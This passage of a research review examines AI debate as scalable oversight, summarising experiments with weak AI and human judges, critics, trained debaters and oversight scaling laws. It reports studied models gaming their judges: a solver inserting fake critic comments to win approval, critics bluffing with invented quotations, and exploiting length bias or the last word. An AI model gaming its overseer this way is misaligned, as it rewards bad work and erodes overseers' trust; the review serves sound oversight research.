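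*Pretraining on the Test Set Is No Longer All You Need* (2025) offers another hint of a threshold. Seven AI models each judged a debate tournament between the same debaters, and six of them ranked the debaters identically. The weakest judge, Mistral 7B, could not tell the debaters apart, apparently because it handled long texts and instructions poorly. But these rankings show only which debaters argued better, and a judge could rank debaters sensibly while often getting the answer wrong.

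Kenton and colleagues also compared one-round debates with three-round debates and found no significant difference. In a one-round debate both sides speak at the same time, so neither can reply to the other. The replies, which are supposed to expose lies, therefore made no detectable difference on these tasks.

To find out why debates failed, they read 24 that the strongest judge had decided wrongly. Twelve were about logic puzzles, and in 11 of those the judge made a logical error of its own. The honest debater had often pointed out the flaw in the other side's argument, but the judge didn't use it. The other twelve were about common misconceptions, and a logical error by the judge explained only one of them. In six, the question was ambiguous and the dishonest debater picked the reading that suited its answer. A judge with better logic would probably have got most of the puzzles right but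 gained much less on the misconceptions, as one would expect if the threshold varies by question.

### A critic that knows more than the judge

Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal ran a similar comparison with newer models in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*. One model, the proposer, writes a solution to a problem. A critic based on the same model assesses whether the solution is correct, the two argue over two rounds, and a weaker model acts as judge. The critic can agree with the proposer, so neither model has to argue against its own assessment. The judge sees the whole problem and the solution. The problems were 976 programming tasks, with hidden tests to check the solutions, and 120 visual puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, where a solver has to infer a rule from a few example grids.

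They compared debate with consultancy, in which the proposer defends its solution without a critic. They also tried two shorter versions, in which the judge sees either the solution alone or the solution and the critic's opening statement. They scored judges by macro-F1, which gives equal weight to performance on correct and incorrect solutions. If 70% of solutions are correct, a judge that approves everything is right 70% of the time but scores only 41 out of 100.

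| Debaters | Judge | Task | Judge solves alone | Debate over consultancy | Critic's opening over solution only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 65% | +14.0 | +18.5 |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | Code | 59% | +1.4 | −1.6 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Code | 52% | −0.2 | +2.3 |
| Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | 29% | +15.7 | +14.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | 13% | +14.0 | +17.7 |

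The gains for the gpt-oss and Qwen3-4B judges are too small to distinguish from zero. On code, only Qwen3.5-35B benefited from debate. It also solved the most problems alone, which might suggest a floor between 59% and 65% of problems solved. The judging scores count against a simple floor, because solving problems and judging solutions are different skills. When shown only the solution, gpt-oss-20B scored 79 and Qwen3.5-35B scored 66. This comparison is rough, since the two judged different sets of solutions.

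The difference in ability between critic and judge explains the results better. In the three pairs where debate helped, the critic was clearly better at telling correct solutions from incorrect ones than the judge was when it saw only the solution. In the other two, the critic was about as good or slightly worse. In all five pairs, the critic was better at checking solutions than at writing them, so that alone isn't enough for debate to help.

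The judge also has to check what the critic says. Elasky and colleagues reviewed samples of correct verdicts to see whether the judge had worked through the solution itself. With debate, the three judges that benefited had done this in at least 91% of the sampled verdicts. For gpt-oss-20B, the rate fell from 82% with consultancy to 31% with debate, and for Qwen3-4B it fell from 67% to 53%. These two tended to summarise the critic's opinion instead of testing it. Each of the five pairs had either both a useful critic and a judge that checks, or neither, so the results cannot show how much each matters on its own.

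Much of the benefit came from judges approving fewer wrong solutions. In consultancy, the proposer's defence made judges more likely to approve a solution whether or not it was correct. In the three successful pairs, judges approved wrong solutions 7 to 10 points less often in debate than in consultancy, and rejected correct ones about as often. This matters for training because approving a wrong solution rewards the model for bad work. When Opus 4.5 saw only the solution, it was biased towards rejecting solutions. Adding the critic's opening raised its approval rate by 33 points for correct solutions and by about 9 points for wrong ones.

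Adding a second consultant did not have the same effect as adding a critic. On code, it made no significant difference for Qwen3.5-35B and lowered Qwen3-4B's score, so the benefit of debate came from an independent check and not just from more text.

### The same debates before a stronger judge

Both the debaters and the judge change between pairs, but in a follow-up on code, Elasky and colleagues changed only the judge. They kept the solutions and speeches from the first pair and replaced the judge, Qwen3.5-35B, with Qwen3.5-122B, which was the same size as the debaters.

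| What the judge sees | Score of Qwen3.5-35B | Score of Qwen3.5-122B |
|---|---|---|
| Solution only | 66.1 | 80.1 |
| Consultancy | 69.2 | 80.5 |
| Solution and critic's opening | 84.6 | 84.7 |
| Debate | 83.3 | 83.7 |

The stronger judge did much better without a critic (consultancy) but hardly any better with one (debate), so debate's advantage shrank from 14 points to about 3. In all three pairs where debate helped, judges who heard the critic scored within 3 points of the critic. The critic's accuracy therefore seems to have limited these judges. A stronger judge can't score much higher if it mostly adopts the critic's view, including when the critic is wrong.

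Longer debates didn't raise that limit. In the successful pairs, judges gave the same verdict after the full debate as after the critic's opening statement in 94% to 99% of cases. Elasky and colleagues also found code debates in which both debaters were right and the judge agreed after the opening, but rejected the solution after the full debate. In these cases, the judge tended to invent its own counterexample, often making an arithmetic mistake.

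A judge's measured strength also depends on its instructions. The original prompt told the judge to distrust the proposer's defence and to demand a worked example. Without these and similar instructions, Qwen3.5-35B scored about 8 points higher in consultancy, and debate's advantage fell by half. The same change lowered gpt-oss-20B's scores, partly because more of its verdicts were in an unusable format. Rewording the prompt could therefore move an apparent threshold in model size.

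If there is a threshold on these tasks, it is probably below Qwen3.5-35B, and there is little evidence about judges that weak. Elasky and colleagues tried a similar swap for the smaller pair, with Qwen3.5-4B as the judge, but they didn't report the scores because the judge got stuck repeating itself so often.

Weak judges can also get nothing from debate on harder questions. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) used expert-level questions and judges weaker than the debaters, and hid no text from the judges. With standard debate, the judges were right 49.2% of the time, about the same as guessing between the two answers. Accuracy rose to 62.1% when the debaters could change their minds and worked together to find the source of their disagreement. That procedure assumes honest debaters, though, and the judge often only had to confirm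 what they had agreed on. The improvement shows that a different procedure can make the judge's task easier, but it doesn't show how strong a judge has to be for debate to work.

### Curves instead of a cut-off

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, tested many more judges. They used 13 models as both debaters and judges, in debates of three rounds, and gave each model separate ratings for the two roles. They used the Elo system from chess, in which the chance of winning depends on the difference between two players' ratings. If J is the judge's rating and D the debaters', the judge's chance of reaching the right verdict is

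1 / (1 + 10^((D − J)/400)).

If the ratings are equal, the judge has a 50% chance of being right. The chance rises to 64% when the judge is 100 points ahead, 76% at 200 points, 91% at 400 and 99% at about 800. The formula has no point at which the chance suddenly jumps.

Engels and colleagues then asked how a model's rating in a role depends on its general ability, which they measured by how often people preferred its answers on the website Chatbot Arena. They proposed that the rating stays flat while the model is too weak for the task. Above some level of general ability, it rises in a straight line until more ability no longer helps, and then it is flat again.

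This curve has a floor, but it doesn't imply a judge threshold. Extra ability improves the judge only between the curve's two bends. Above the upper bend, the judge's accuracy stays at the value the formula gives, which is always below 100%. A sharp threshold would look like an almost vertical rise between the bends. In the debates, judges' ratings rose with general ability on three of the four sets of questions and were mostly flat on the fourth. Each set had only 20 questions, so the experiment could have missed a fairly sudden change. Every debate had three rounds, so the experiment couldn't show whether longer debates would have helped the better judges more.

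The study also estimates that oversight by debate would succeed 51.7% of the time against a system 400 points stronger than the overseer in general ability, even with the best number of intermediate overseers. This was the highest rate among the four kinds of oversight it tested, but a judge who guesses in a debate is right half the time, whereas an overseer acting at random in the other three would almost always fail. The 400-point gap is also larger than any in the data, because the models' general ratings spanned only 274 points.

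### An absolute level or a relative gap?

The Elo formula makes success depend on the gap between the judge's and the debaters' ratings. But Engels and colleagues found that the debaters' ratings hardly changed with their general ability, perhaps because a better liar also faced a better opponent. If the debaters' ratings are nearly constant, accuracy depends almost entirely on the judge's rating. This suggests that the judge's absolute ability matters most, while Elasky and colleagues' results suggest that the gap between judge and debaters does.

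The two findings are compatible because they concern different quantities. Engels and colleagues measured how often judges were right after a debate. Elasky and colleagues focused mainly on how much debate improved the judge's performance compared with having no critic. Suppose one judge is right 60% of the time alone and 85% with debate, while a second is right 82% alone and 86% with debate. The second judge is more accurate but gains only 4 points, compared with 25 for the first. A small gain can therefore mean that the judge needs little help, and a large gain doesn't show that its verdicts are reliable. The judge threshold is about accuracy after debate, so the size of the gain alone isn't enough to locate it.

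The gap between judge and debaters in the ability to tell right answers from wrong ones best explains when prompted debate helps. The gap in general ability explains this poorly. In Elasky and colleagues' code tasks, the Qwen3-4B judge trailed its debaters by 13 points in problems solved and gained nothing from debate, while the Qwen3.5-35B judge trailed by 9 points and its score rose 14 points.

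Even with the right kind of gap, debate helps only if the judge can use the critic's argument. Carro and colleagues gave the same debates to eight AI judges and found that GPT-5.2 became more accurate, while the accuracy of Gemma-3-4B, a much smaller model, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. This is consistent with a minimum level of competence, as are the failures of Gemma 7B and Mistral 7B. That minimum seems to depend on the task and the prompt, and no study has found a single level at which all judges begin to benefit.

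There is even less evidence for an absolute level above which verdicts approach 100% correct. Kenton and colleagues and Elasky and colleagues varied the number of rounds with the same judge, and neither found that more rounds helped. This is some evidence against convergence on their tasks, but a fairly weak test of the conjecture, because prompted models may not use the extra rounds well. Debaters trained to win might use them better. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), which studied training on an AI judge's feedback, an extra rebuttal helped a weakened judge.

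## When debaters are trained to win, do extra rounds help a weak judge?

The conjecture assumes that debaters play optimally. Training brings them closer to this than prompting does, because a model learns to make more of the kinds of arguments its judge rewards. One part of *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Google DeepMind, August 2026) comes closest so far to an experiment that trains debaters and varies both judge strength and debate length.

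### Training against a judge that never learns

The DeepMind team trained one model, of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class, to play both debaters. Alice solves a competition mathematics problem and Bob criticises her solution. The team used a smaller model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, as the judge and kept it unchanged. On its own, the judge solved about 67% of the held-out test problems. Alice started slightly below that level and soon passed it.

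The judge decides only whether Alice's final answer is right. It votes eight times, and if six of the votes go to Alice, she earns 0.75 and Bob earns 0.25. The researchers used the correct answers only for measurement, not for training.

They compared three formats:

- Alice's solution only, which is ordinary reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF)
- a solution and Bob's critique
- a solution, a critique and Alice's rebuttal

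As an upper reference point, they also trained Alice with the correct answers as the reward.

To score the judge, they used the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC). Let TP be the number of correct solutions the judge accepts, FN the correct ones it rejects, TN the wrong ones it rejects and FP the wrong ones it accepts. Then

MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)).

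A perfect judge has a Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) of 1, and a judge that guesses has an MCC of about 0. Suppose 70 of 100 solutions are correct, and the judge accepts 65 of those and 15 of the 30 wrong ones. The judge is right 80% of the time and its MCC is 0.49. If Alice learns to persuade the judge, so that it accepts 68 correct solutions and 27 wrong ones, its accuracy falls to 71% and its MCC falls to 0.15. The team defined reward hacking as a fall in MCC during training.

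When Alice trained without an opponent, her reward kept rising while her accuracy peaked and then fell. She learned to write comments as if she were the judge or Bob, who wasn't taking part. About 30% of the way through training, about 90% of her solutions contained such comments, and by 60% of the way through, almost all did. The judge's own responses shrank from 3,000 words to 500.

One problem asked in how many orders a secretary might type the letters left after lunch, given that letter 8 of 9 was already done. Alice answered 128 because she assumed that letter 9 would always be typed first in the afternoon. It could also have been typed before lunch or later in the afternoon. The correct answer is 704. Her solution included an imaginary Bob who could find no flaws, and the judge accepted it.

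With a real Bob, the judge's MCC held up for much longer and Alice's accuracy stayed near its peak. That peak was 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without Bob and 77.3% with the correct answers as the reward, so debate closed about 45% of the gap between them. The gain of two percentage points is modest and comes from four training runs with debate and three without. The team puts the probability that debate is really better at 99.9%, but says this is overconfident because it treats several attempts at the same problem as independent. They consider it more important that accuracy stayed high, because on a task without an answer key, developers couldn't see when accuracy had peaked and so wouldn't know when to stop training.

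### A weaker judge and a longer debate

The team then weakened the judge by switching off its private reasoning and limiting its response to fewer than 50 words. The judge was then unlikely to solve the problems itself, so it had to rely more on the debaters.

| Format | Normal judge | Weakened judge |
|---|---|---|
| Solution only | MCC falls steadily, and accuracy drops after its peak | Alice learns to fool the judge fastest |
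| Solution and critique | MCC holds up for much longer | Better than solution only, but MCC falls much more than with the normal judge |
| Solution, critique and rebuttal | No better than a critique alone, in preliminary runs | Best of the three, with accuracy close to that of the normal judge with a critique |

So one more statement nearly made up for a large loss of judging ability. The critique had already maintained the normal judge's performance, and the extra statement did not improve it. This is some evidence that a longer debate can substitute for a stronger judge, at least over this small range.

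This is much weaker evidence of convergence. Even with the rebuttal, the weakened judge's MCC declined during training, at about the same rate as the normal judge's MCC with a critique alone but from a lower start. The team suggests that the rate of decline may matter more than the level for keeping Alice accurate. But the conjecture is about verdicts under optimal play, and here the verdicts got worse as the debaters got better at winning.

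Also, the accuracy figures give the share of problems that Alice solves, not a(s, n), the share of correct verdicts. Even training on the correct answers got her only to 77.3%, so we should not expect her accuracy to approach 100% as debates get longer, however good the judge is.

The test also covers only two judges and at most three statements, so accuracy might keep rising with more statements or level off after the third. The rebuttal both lengthens the debate and gives Alice the last word. In the simple game trees discussed earlier, the judge's threshold depended heavily on who moved last. A fourth statement, from Bob, would help separate the two effects.

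It is hard to tell how close these debaters came to optimal play. The team matched versions of Alice and Bob from different points in training against each other, using the normal judge and a critique of up to 100 words. Bob improved for roughly the first quarter of training and Alice for the first 40%, after which neither got consistently better. This plateau could mean that they were near an equilibrium, or that they had stopped learning before getting near one.

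### How critics beat the judge

In early runs, the team didn't limit the length of Bob's critiques. The critiques grew much longer, the judge was biased towards long answers, and Bob soon won on almost every problem. In a post also titled *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, the team adds that Alice's accuracy collapsed. The team fixed this by limiting critiques to 50, 100 or 150 words, and now thinks that critics will probably learn to hack the judge unless the rules restrict them. The judge therefore did worse when critiques were longer, but an extra statement of limited length helped the weakened judge. A drawback of the limit is that some real errors take more than 150 words to explain.

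Bob also has an advantage because he sees Alice's solution before he speaks, while she has to write one that will survive whatever he says. The post compares him to a defence attorney who argues as strongly as he can whether or not his client is guilty. Since only Alice's first answer matters after training, the team doesn't mind if Bob lies, provided that his lies make her more careful. In most runs, Bob was instructed to confirm correct solutions, and early in training he often did. By the end he rarely conceded, because he was rewarded only when Alice lost.

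The normal judge could handle much of this. In one debate, Alice claimed that an expression had its minimum at a point the variables can never reach. Bob pointed this out in a few sentences, and the judge checked his claim and ruled against her. In another, Alice's solution was correct, but Bob claimed she had mishandled a special case. The judge worked through the algebra and rejected his objection.

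Bob mostly bluffed against the weakened judge when Alice was not allowed a rebuttal. He invented quotations from her solution, claimed she had misread the problem, and wrote in bold and capital letters. His valid criticisms were nearly all about copying mistakes. When Alice was allowed a rebuttal, she answered in the same style, with accusations and capitals, yet the judge began to pay more attention to the mathematics. The team calls the better verdicts tentative evidence for extra rounds, but admits neither debater behaved as they had hoped.

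A correct verdict can be weak evidence that the judge checked the argument, as one of these debates shows. Alice had solved the problem correctly. Bob named no error and only asked the judge to look closely at her calculus. Alice replied that the calculus was standard and his criticism baseless. The judge ruled for her in four sentences, none of which discussed the calculus.

The team also tested whether a debater who knows the truth can convince the judge of it. They stopped training Alice and used the correct answers to train Bob. When they rewarded Bob for classifying her solutions himself, he became reasonably good at it. When they rewarded him for leading the judge to the correct verdict, he improved only slowly. They suspect that the judge's votes were too noisy to learn from or that its verdicts were too hard to change. Either way, Bob was better at recognising errors than at using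 them to persuade the judge, which suggests that his learning in the main experiment stopped short of optimal play.

Tricks may also be easier to learn than mathematics. When the team repeated the training with a fifth of the problems, what Alice learned from the correct answers carried over to new problems much less well, but what she learned about pleasing the judge carried over almost as well as before. Their explanation is that the judge makes similar mistakes on all sorts of questions, while mathematical skill is more specific. The judge's mistakes are systematic errors in the sense used earlier.

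### Better answers from worse verdicts

*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* contrasts its results with a concurrent experiment by Wells and colleagues (2026), in which Alice's accuracy rose while Bob increasingly exploited the judge. Wells and colleagues trained Qwen3-30B on easier mathematics problems, with the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B as the judge. In their longest format, Bob spoke twice. He learned to call the solution correct at first and then call it wrong in his final statement, when Alice could no longer reply. The judge rejected more and more correct solutions. A stronger judge made the same mistake, but the problem developed more slowly.

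Alice could still improve because training depends on the difference in reward between correct and wrong solutions. Suppose the judge accepts 20% of correct solutions and 5% of wrong ones. It rejects most correct solutions, but they still earn four times as much reward on average as wrong ones. The DeepMind team saw something similar when they told both debaters to mislead the weakened judge. Bob kept inventing errors and the verdicts got worse, but Alice gave up her wrong answers and reached about the same peak accuracy as usual. Debate can therefore work as a training method even when the judge's verdicts are far from converging on the truth.

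The DeepMind team thinks the difference between the two experiments comes partly from the task. Qwen3-30B could already solve most of its problems and the judging was already easy, so Wells and colleagues limited the model's reasoning to 768 tokens (word fragments) to leave room for improvement. Bob then had less to gain from getting better at finding real errors. The last word probably mattered too, and Wells and colleagues name it as a flaw in their rules.

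### Does the critic need training?

Arcadia Alignment, a research group, looked for a cheaper way to study these effects and used best-of-N selection, in which a model writes many answers and the one the judge scores highest counts as its move. For each question, the group collected 50 solutions, 50 critiques of each solution and 20 rebuttals to each critique, which makes more than 50,000 texts per question. They could then calculate what would happen if Alice or Bob chose the best of 1, 10 or 20 attempts. The debaters were copies of Claude Sonnet 4.6, and the main judge was Qwen3.6-35B, which had to answer yes or no without reasoning first.

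On programming problems, selecting Alice's solutions by the judge's score alone made them more convincing and less accurate. Adding a critique reversed this, and adding a rebuttal raised accuracy further. The rebuttal also helped on visual puzzles. On Lean proofs, it lowered accuracy while raising Alice's win rate, so it mainly helped her defend bad proofs. Letting Alice think for longer on those proofs also helped more than adding a debate.

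When the researchers let the judge reason about the programming problems before voting, Alice became more accurate in the format without a critic, but accuracy hardly changed in the other formats. Debate therefore helped the stronger judge less, as in the DeepMind experiment. This test had only 28 questions, though, and only 10 of them were programming problems.

Choosing Bob's best critiques instead of taking them at random made almost no difference overall. It helped on half of the programming problems, where the better critiques contained a worked counterexample. In one of these problems, Alice's formula gave 6 for a small test case. In an ineffective critique, Bob also calculated 6 and found nothing wrong. In a critique that completely convinced the judge, he gave the answer as 4. The true value is 5, so the judge reached the right verdict because of a wrong calculation.

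The DeepMind team reached a different conclusion about training the critic. In their preliminary runs, a critic that didn't learn was no better than having no critic, or even worse. Under reinforcement learning, Alice can discover a trick that works against the same critic on every question, and a Bob who never learns can't respond. She can't discover such a trick under best-of-N selection, which only picks from what a model would already write on one question. Arcadia Alignment's researchers list this as a limitation of their method and also say that their questions may have been too easy to need a better critic. Wu et al. (2026) likewise found in *RLAC* that critics which keep learning work better than fixed ones on factual writing and code. Their method uses an external check to establish whether the critic is right, so the critic gains much less from bluffing.

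### When an extra round helps

Before these experiments, Arnesen, Rein and Michael had trained a small model, Llama 3 8B, to debate questions about short stories that the judge couldn't see (*Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, 2024). The judge, a version of GPT-4 Turbo, became 4 percentage points more accurate as the debaters improved. Training a consultant brought no such gain. The trained debaters quoted almost twice as many words from the stories, and their arguments also worked on a different judge, which suggests they had learned more than the first judge's quirks.

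However, the debaters' replies to each other did little to improve accuracy. The judge was right 77% of the time with debate and 75% of the time when it read two consultants who had never seen each other's arguments. Its verdicts were as accurate after one round of debate as after two. The judge was a far more capable model than the debaters and lacked only the text, so it mostly needed quotations.

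| Experiment | Judge | Last speaker in the longest format | Effect of the extra round |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, normal judge | Smaller model that reasons at length | Alice | None |
| The same, weakened judge | Same model without private reasoning | Alice | Better verdicts and more accurate solutions |
| Wells and colleagues | Much smaller model | Bob | Judge rejects more and more correct solutions |
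| Arcadia Alignment | Smaller model that answers in one word | Alice | More accurate code and puzzle solutions, less accurate proofs |
| Arnesen and colleagues | More capable model that cannot see the text | Both at once | None |

An extra round seems to help when the judge can't check the solution alone and would otherwise believe a bluffing critic, because the rebuttal partly offsets the critic's advantage. If Alice is already too convincing, as with the Lean proofs, a rebuttal makes things worse, and a judge who can do most of the checking hardly needs one. This explanation fits all five rows, but it remains a guess because the experiments differ in many other ways. If it is right, adding rounds is not a reliable substitute for a better judge, because the benefit depends on which debater the judge already believes too readily.

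## Are people without help good enough as judges?

Experiments with AI judges can't show whether people are above the judge threshold, because a model may fail where a person would succeed, or the other way round. Tests with human judges are slower and smaller, and in the earliest ones people also had to play the debaters.

### The first attempts

In *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, Irving and Askell describe a game about a photograph of a cat or a dog that only the debaters can see. The debaters draw rectangles to show the judge where an ear or a wall is, and at the end each reveals a single pixel. The honest debater usually won in informal play, but Irving and Askell didn't trust the result, because a judge could ask both players to name as many details as possible in 15 seconds, which is much harder for someone inventing a picture than for someone describing a real one. That test might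 not work on an AI debater, which might lie as fluently as it tells the truth.

They also tried a few debates between experts in theoretical computer science. One was about whether the classes P and BPP are probably equal, meaning that tossing coins doesn't let a computer solve more problems quickly. The debaters could point to short excerpts from mathematical definitions on Wikipedia. The judge, a layperson who was present throughout, misunderstood the question and picked the liar. The honest debater didn't know what the judge was thinking, so they never corrected the mistake. In a second debate, they let a judge ask questions along the way.

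This failure had little to do with how well people weigh arguments. Even a person who does that well could get the verdict wrong if nobody noticed a misunderstanding at the start.

### Short debates about stories

The first controlled experiments used QuALITY, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions about long texts, mostly science fiction stories of about 5,000 words. Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022), in *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, hired writers to argue for the right answer and a wrong answer to each question. Each argument had at most 500 characters and came with one to three quotations from the story. The judges were 194 online workers, who had 90 seconds to look at the story and any other material the researchers gave them.

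Some judges got only the story, some also got the quotations, and some got the quotations and the arguments. Quotations made judges more accurate, but adding the arguments didn't help further. A quarter of the workers who answered a follow-up survey said they mistrusted the arguments, though their judgments were no better or worse than the others'. The two writers had not seen each other's work, so neither could point out flaws in the other's argument.

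To fix this, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022), in *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions*, added a round of rebuttals. In one story, an alien ship has captured some people, and the question is what the ship mainly cares about. One writer cited the ship's mention of its "masters" to argue that it wanted to deliver the captives unharmed to bounty hunters. The opposing writer replied that the story never mentions bounty hunters.

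The researchers tested 32 judges and kept the best 16, who had up to five minutes for each judgment and could look at the story. They answered once after the opening arguments and again after the rebuttals, or abstained if they were unsure. When they did answer, judges who read the arguments were right 78% of the time after each round. Judges who saw only the quotations were right 81% of the time after each round, a difference that could be due to chance. When the researchers made wrong answers more costly, judges abstained more often, and all four figures rose to 82% or 83%.

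The arguments didn't help the judges, even though reviewers of a sample of the debates rated the arguments for the correct answers higher than those for the incorrect ones. But the judges could search the story themselves, so the arguments could only help by telling them something that a few minutes of reading didn't.

### Skilled debaters and a hidden story

Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) obtained the first clearly positive result in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*. They used hard questions from the same collection but didn't let the judge see any of the story. The 19 participants, 12 of them from New York University's debate team, took turns as debaters and judges. Debaters could write up to 750 characters per turn, including up to 250 of quotation, and the software highlighted genuine quotations so that judges could rely on them.

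Judges stated a probability for each answer after every round and decided when to stop. Their score rose with the probability they gave the right answer and fell slightly with each extra round. In the consultancies used for comparison, the consultant argued for the wrong answer half the time.

| Who argued | Debates | Correct after debate | Consultancies | Correct after consultancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
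| People | 154 | 84% | 96 | 74% |
| GPT-4 | 87 | 78% | 76 | 80% |

With human debaters, judges were 10 percentage points more accurate in debate than in consultancy (p = 0.04), and debates averaged 2.7 rounds instead of 4. Some of the questions were flawed, so Michael and colleagues estimate that even a perfect judge would have scored about 92.5%. The study wasn't fully controlled, because they introduced consultancy and the GPT-4 debaters partway through.

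GPT-4 was unpersuasive when it argued for wrong answers. When it did so as a consultant, judges were right 87% of the time, compared with 74% when it argued for the right answer. When human consultants argued for a wrong answer, judges were right 60% of the time. So more skilled arguers seem to make judges less accurate in consultancy and more accurate in debate, although the differences between the human and GPT-4 results are too small to be sure.

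Judges got about 25 of the human debates wrong. In 46% of these, the honest debater failed to use important evidence, and in 38% the judge missed a clear argument that the honest debater had made. In a third of them, the judge stopped too early, either after one round or straight after changing sides, so nobody could answer the judge's latest reasoning. Optimal debaters would fail to use important evidence less often, but the other two kinds of mistake are the judge's.

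The better half of the judges were right at least 90% of the time, and the top two were right in all 36 debates they judged between them. This might mean some people are much closer to the threshold than others. But if each of the two judged 18 debates, a judge with 84% accuracy would have about a 4% chance of getting all 18 right, so one or two perfect records among 19 participants could be luck.

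*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) also hid the text from the judge but used language models as debaters. According to Carro and colleagues, debate helped people substantially in that study and also helped AI judges that were weaker than the debaters. These AI judges couldn't know the answers beforehand, so they started near 50% and had much room to improve. Making the debaters more persuasive improved the judges' accuracy, which agrees with the trend Michael and colleagues saw between GPT-4 and skilled people.

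### Judges who already have an opinion

Few of the judges in the hidden-story debates began with an opinion. In 91% of Michael and colleagues' sessions, the judge's first estimate was between 45% and 55%. People usually have stronger opinions about important questions before they hear the arguments.

Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, had people with mainstream or sceptical views about COVID-19 judge factual claims about it. Across 448 debate sessions, both groups were more accurate with debate than with consultancy, and the mainstream group benefited more. Debate also reduced overconfidence among the sceptics.

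Consultancy, in which a single AI argues for one side, could make judges less accurate. When the consultant argued against what judges already believed, their accuracy fell from 62.8% to 58.7%. Among judges with mainstream views, it fell from 65.5% to 52.6%. These judges were often right at first, and the consultant talked some of them out of the correct answer.

### People who defer to the AI

Judges who expect the AI to be right may also accept its answers without checking them. *Confirmation Bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) reports signs of this in an experiment from *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman and colleagues, 2022). In that experiment, people who could chat with a language model answered difficult questions better than the model alone or people without it. The experiment involved no debate, but it encouraged researchers to think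 that people can supervise models that know more than they do.

On the factual questions in that experiment, participants who answered correctly had exchanged fewer messages with the model (4.5 on average) than those who answered incorrectly (5.6), and those who sent none did best. Recchia and colleagues suggest that many people answered when they knew the answer and otherwise accepted what the model said. Suppose a person knows the answers to 30% of the questions and the model is right on 70% of the rest. Together they score 79% without the person catching any of the model's errors. This works only while people know things that the model gets wrong. The explanation doesn't fit the questions about stories, where people had no knowledge to contribute and the number of messages made no difference.

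The same researchers then asked 192 people to answer questions in specialised fields such as law and surgery. Everyone could chat with GPT-3.5, and half also read a one-turn debate in which the model argued for both answers. The model alone was right 75% of the time. People who only chatted with it scored 69%, and people who also read the debate scored 73%, so even they did no better than if they had accepted the model's answer every time.

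In the main experiment, 106 freelancers saw GPT-4's answers to 48 questions and spent about 20 minutes researching each one online. Afterward, they were more confident in the model's answer, even when it was wrong. One participant reported finding nothing that disputed the AI's answer and concluded that it must be right. Half of the participants also received research suggestions from the same model, but these did not help (73% correct, compared with 74% without suggestions).

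Many debate experiments avoid this problem by having the AI argue for the wrong answer half the time, so judges gain nothing by deferring to it. But this also makes consultancy a low bar for debate to beat. Recchia and colleagues know of no published test in which human judges using any oversight method did better than they would with a leading model that argued for the answer it thought correct. Debate can be useful without passing such a test, since its purpose is to catch a model that can't be trusted.

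### People and AI models judge the same debates

Carro and colleagues tested judges on unfamiliar subjects and used no hidden text. They wrote 100 pairs of opposing statements about ten scientific and technical developments, such as quantum computers and supersonic aircraft. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 defended the statements in each pair, with three turns of at most 100 words each. Each person judged one debate, answered the question before and after, and agreed not to look anything up.

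Of the 92 people in the main debate condition, 38 (41.3%) were right before the debate and 53 (57.6%) were right after it. Nineteen changed from wrong to right and four from right to wrong. Consultancy changed more people's answers than debate did, but about equally in both directions. Among 80 people, 16 changed to the right answer and 18 to the wrong one, so accuracy fell from 51.3% to 48.8%. Their average confidence still rose from 57 to 73 out of 100, a larger rise than with debate.

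The gain from debate may be smaller than these figures suggest, because the debate group happened to start well below 50%. Final accuracy differed by only 9 points between debate and consultancy, which could be chance with groups of this size. Two other groups in the study also judged a debate alone before discussing it with others, and their accuracy rose by 11 points (127 people) and 4 points (105 people). Across all 324 people, accuracy rose from 48.5% to 58.6%, a real improvement over guessing that still left four in ten verdicts wrong.

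A wrong belief about the general topic made the task much harder. Among people in the main condition who held one, for example that no supersonic aircraft has ever existed, debate raised accuracy on the specific question from 20% to 44%, so most still chose the false statement. Among people with the correct general belief, accuracy rose from 62% to 70%.

In another test, 89 people read one debate and then answered a question about a different aspect of the same topic. They were right 58% of the time, about as often as people who answered the question they had just seen debated. They may have learned something about the topic, but their accuracy was not significantly better than guessing.

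The AI judges saw the same debates under two conditions. In the first, the researchers gave them no belief to adopt. In the second, the researchers told them to adopt a general belief about the topic, and this belief was right in half the cases and wrong in the other half.

| AI judge | As itself: before debate | As itself: after | With an assigned belief: before | With an assigned belief: after |
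|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 84.8% | 90.4% | 51.5% | 52.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% | 52.5% | 53.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% | 50.3% | 60.1% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.8% | 53.8% | 60.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 78.9% | 52.3% | 50.8% |

Only three of these ten changes are statistically significant: those for GPT-5.2 judging as itself, and for GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro judging with assigned beliefs. Claude Sonnet 4 was the only AI judge also tested with consultancy, which lowered its accuracy from 84.4% to 76.6% when it judged as itself. Three small open models became less accurate after debate, and the drop was statistically significant for Gemma-3-4B.

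When the models in the table judged as themselves, they were right far more often than people, both before and after the debate, probably because they had seen the facts in training. That left them little to learn from the debates. In the second condition, they had instructions to keep to an assigned point of view but give it up if the arguments were strong enough, so their verdicts partly measure how they handled conflicting instructions. People had neither the knowledge nor the instructions, so their larger gains from the debates don't show that they are better judges.

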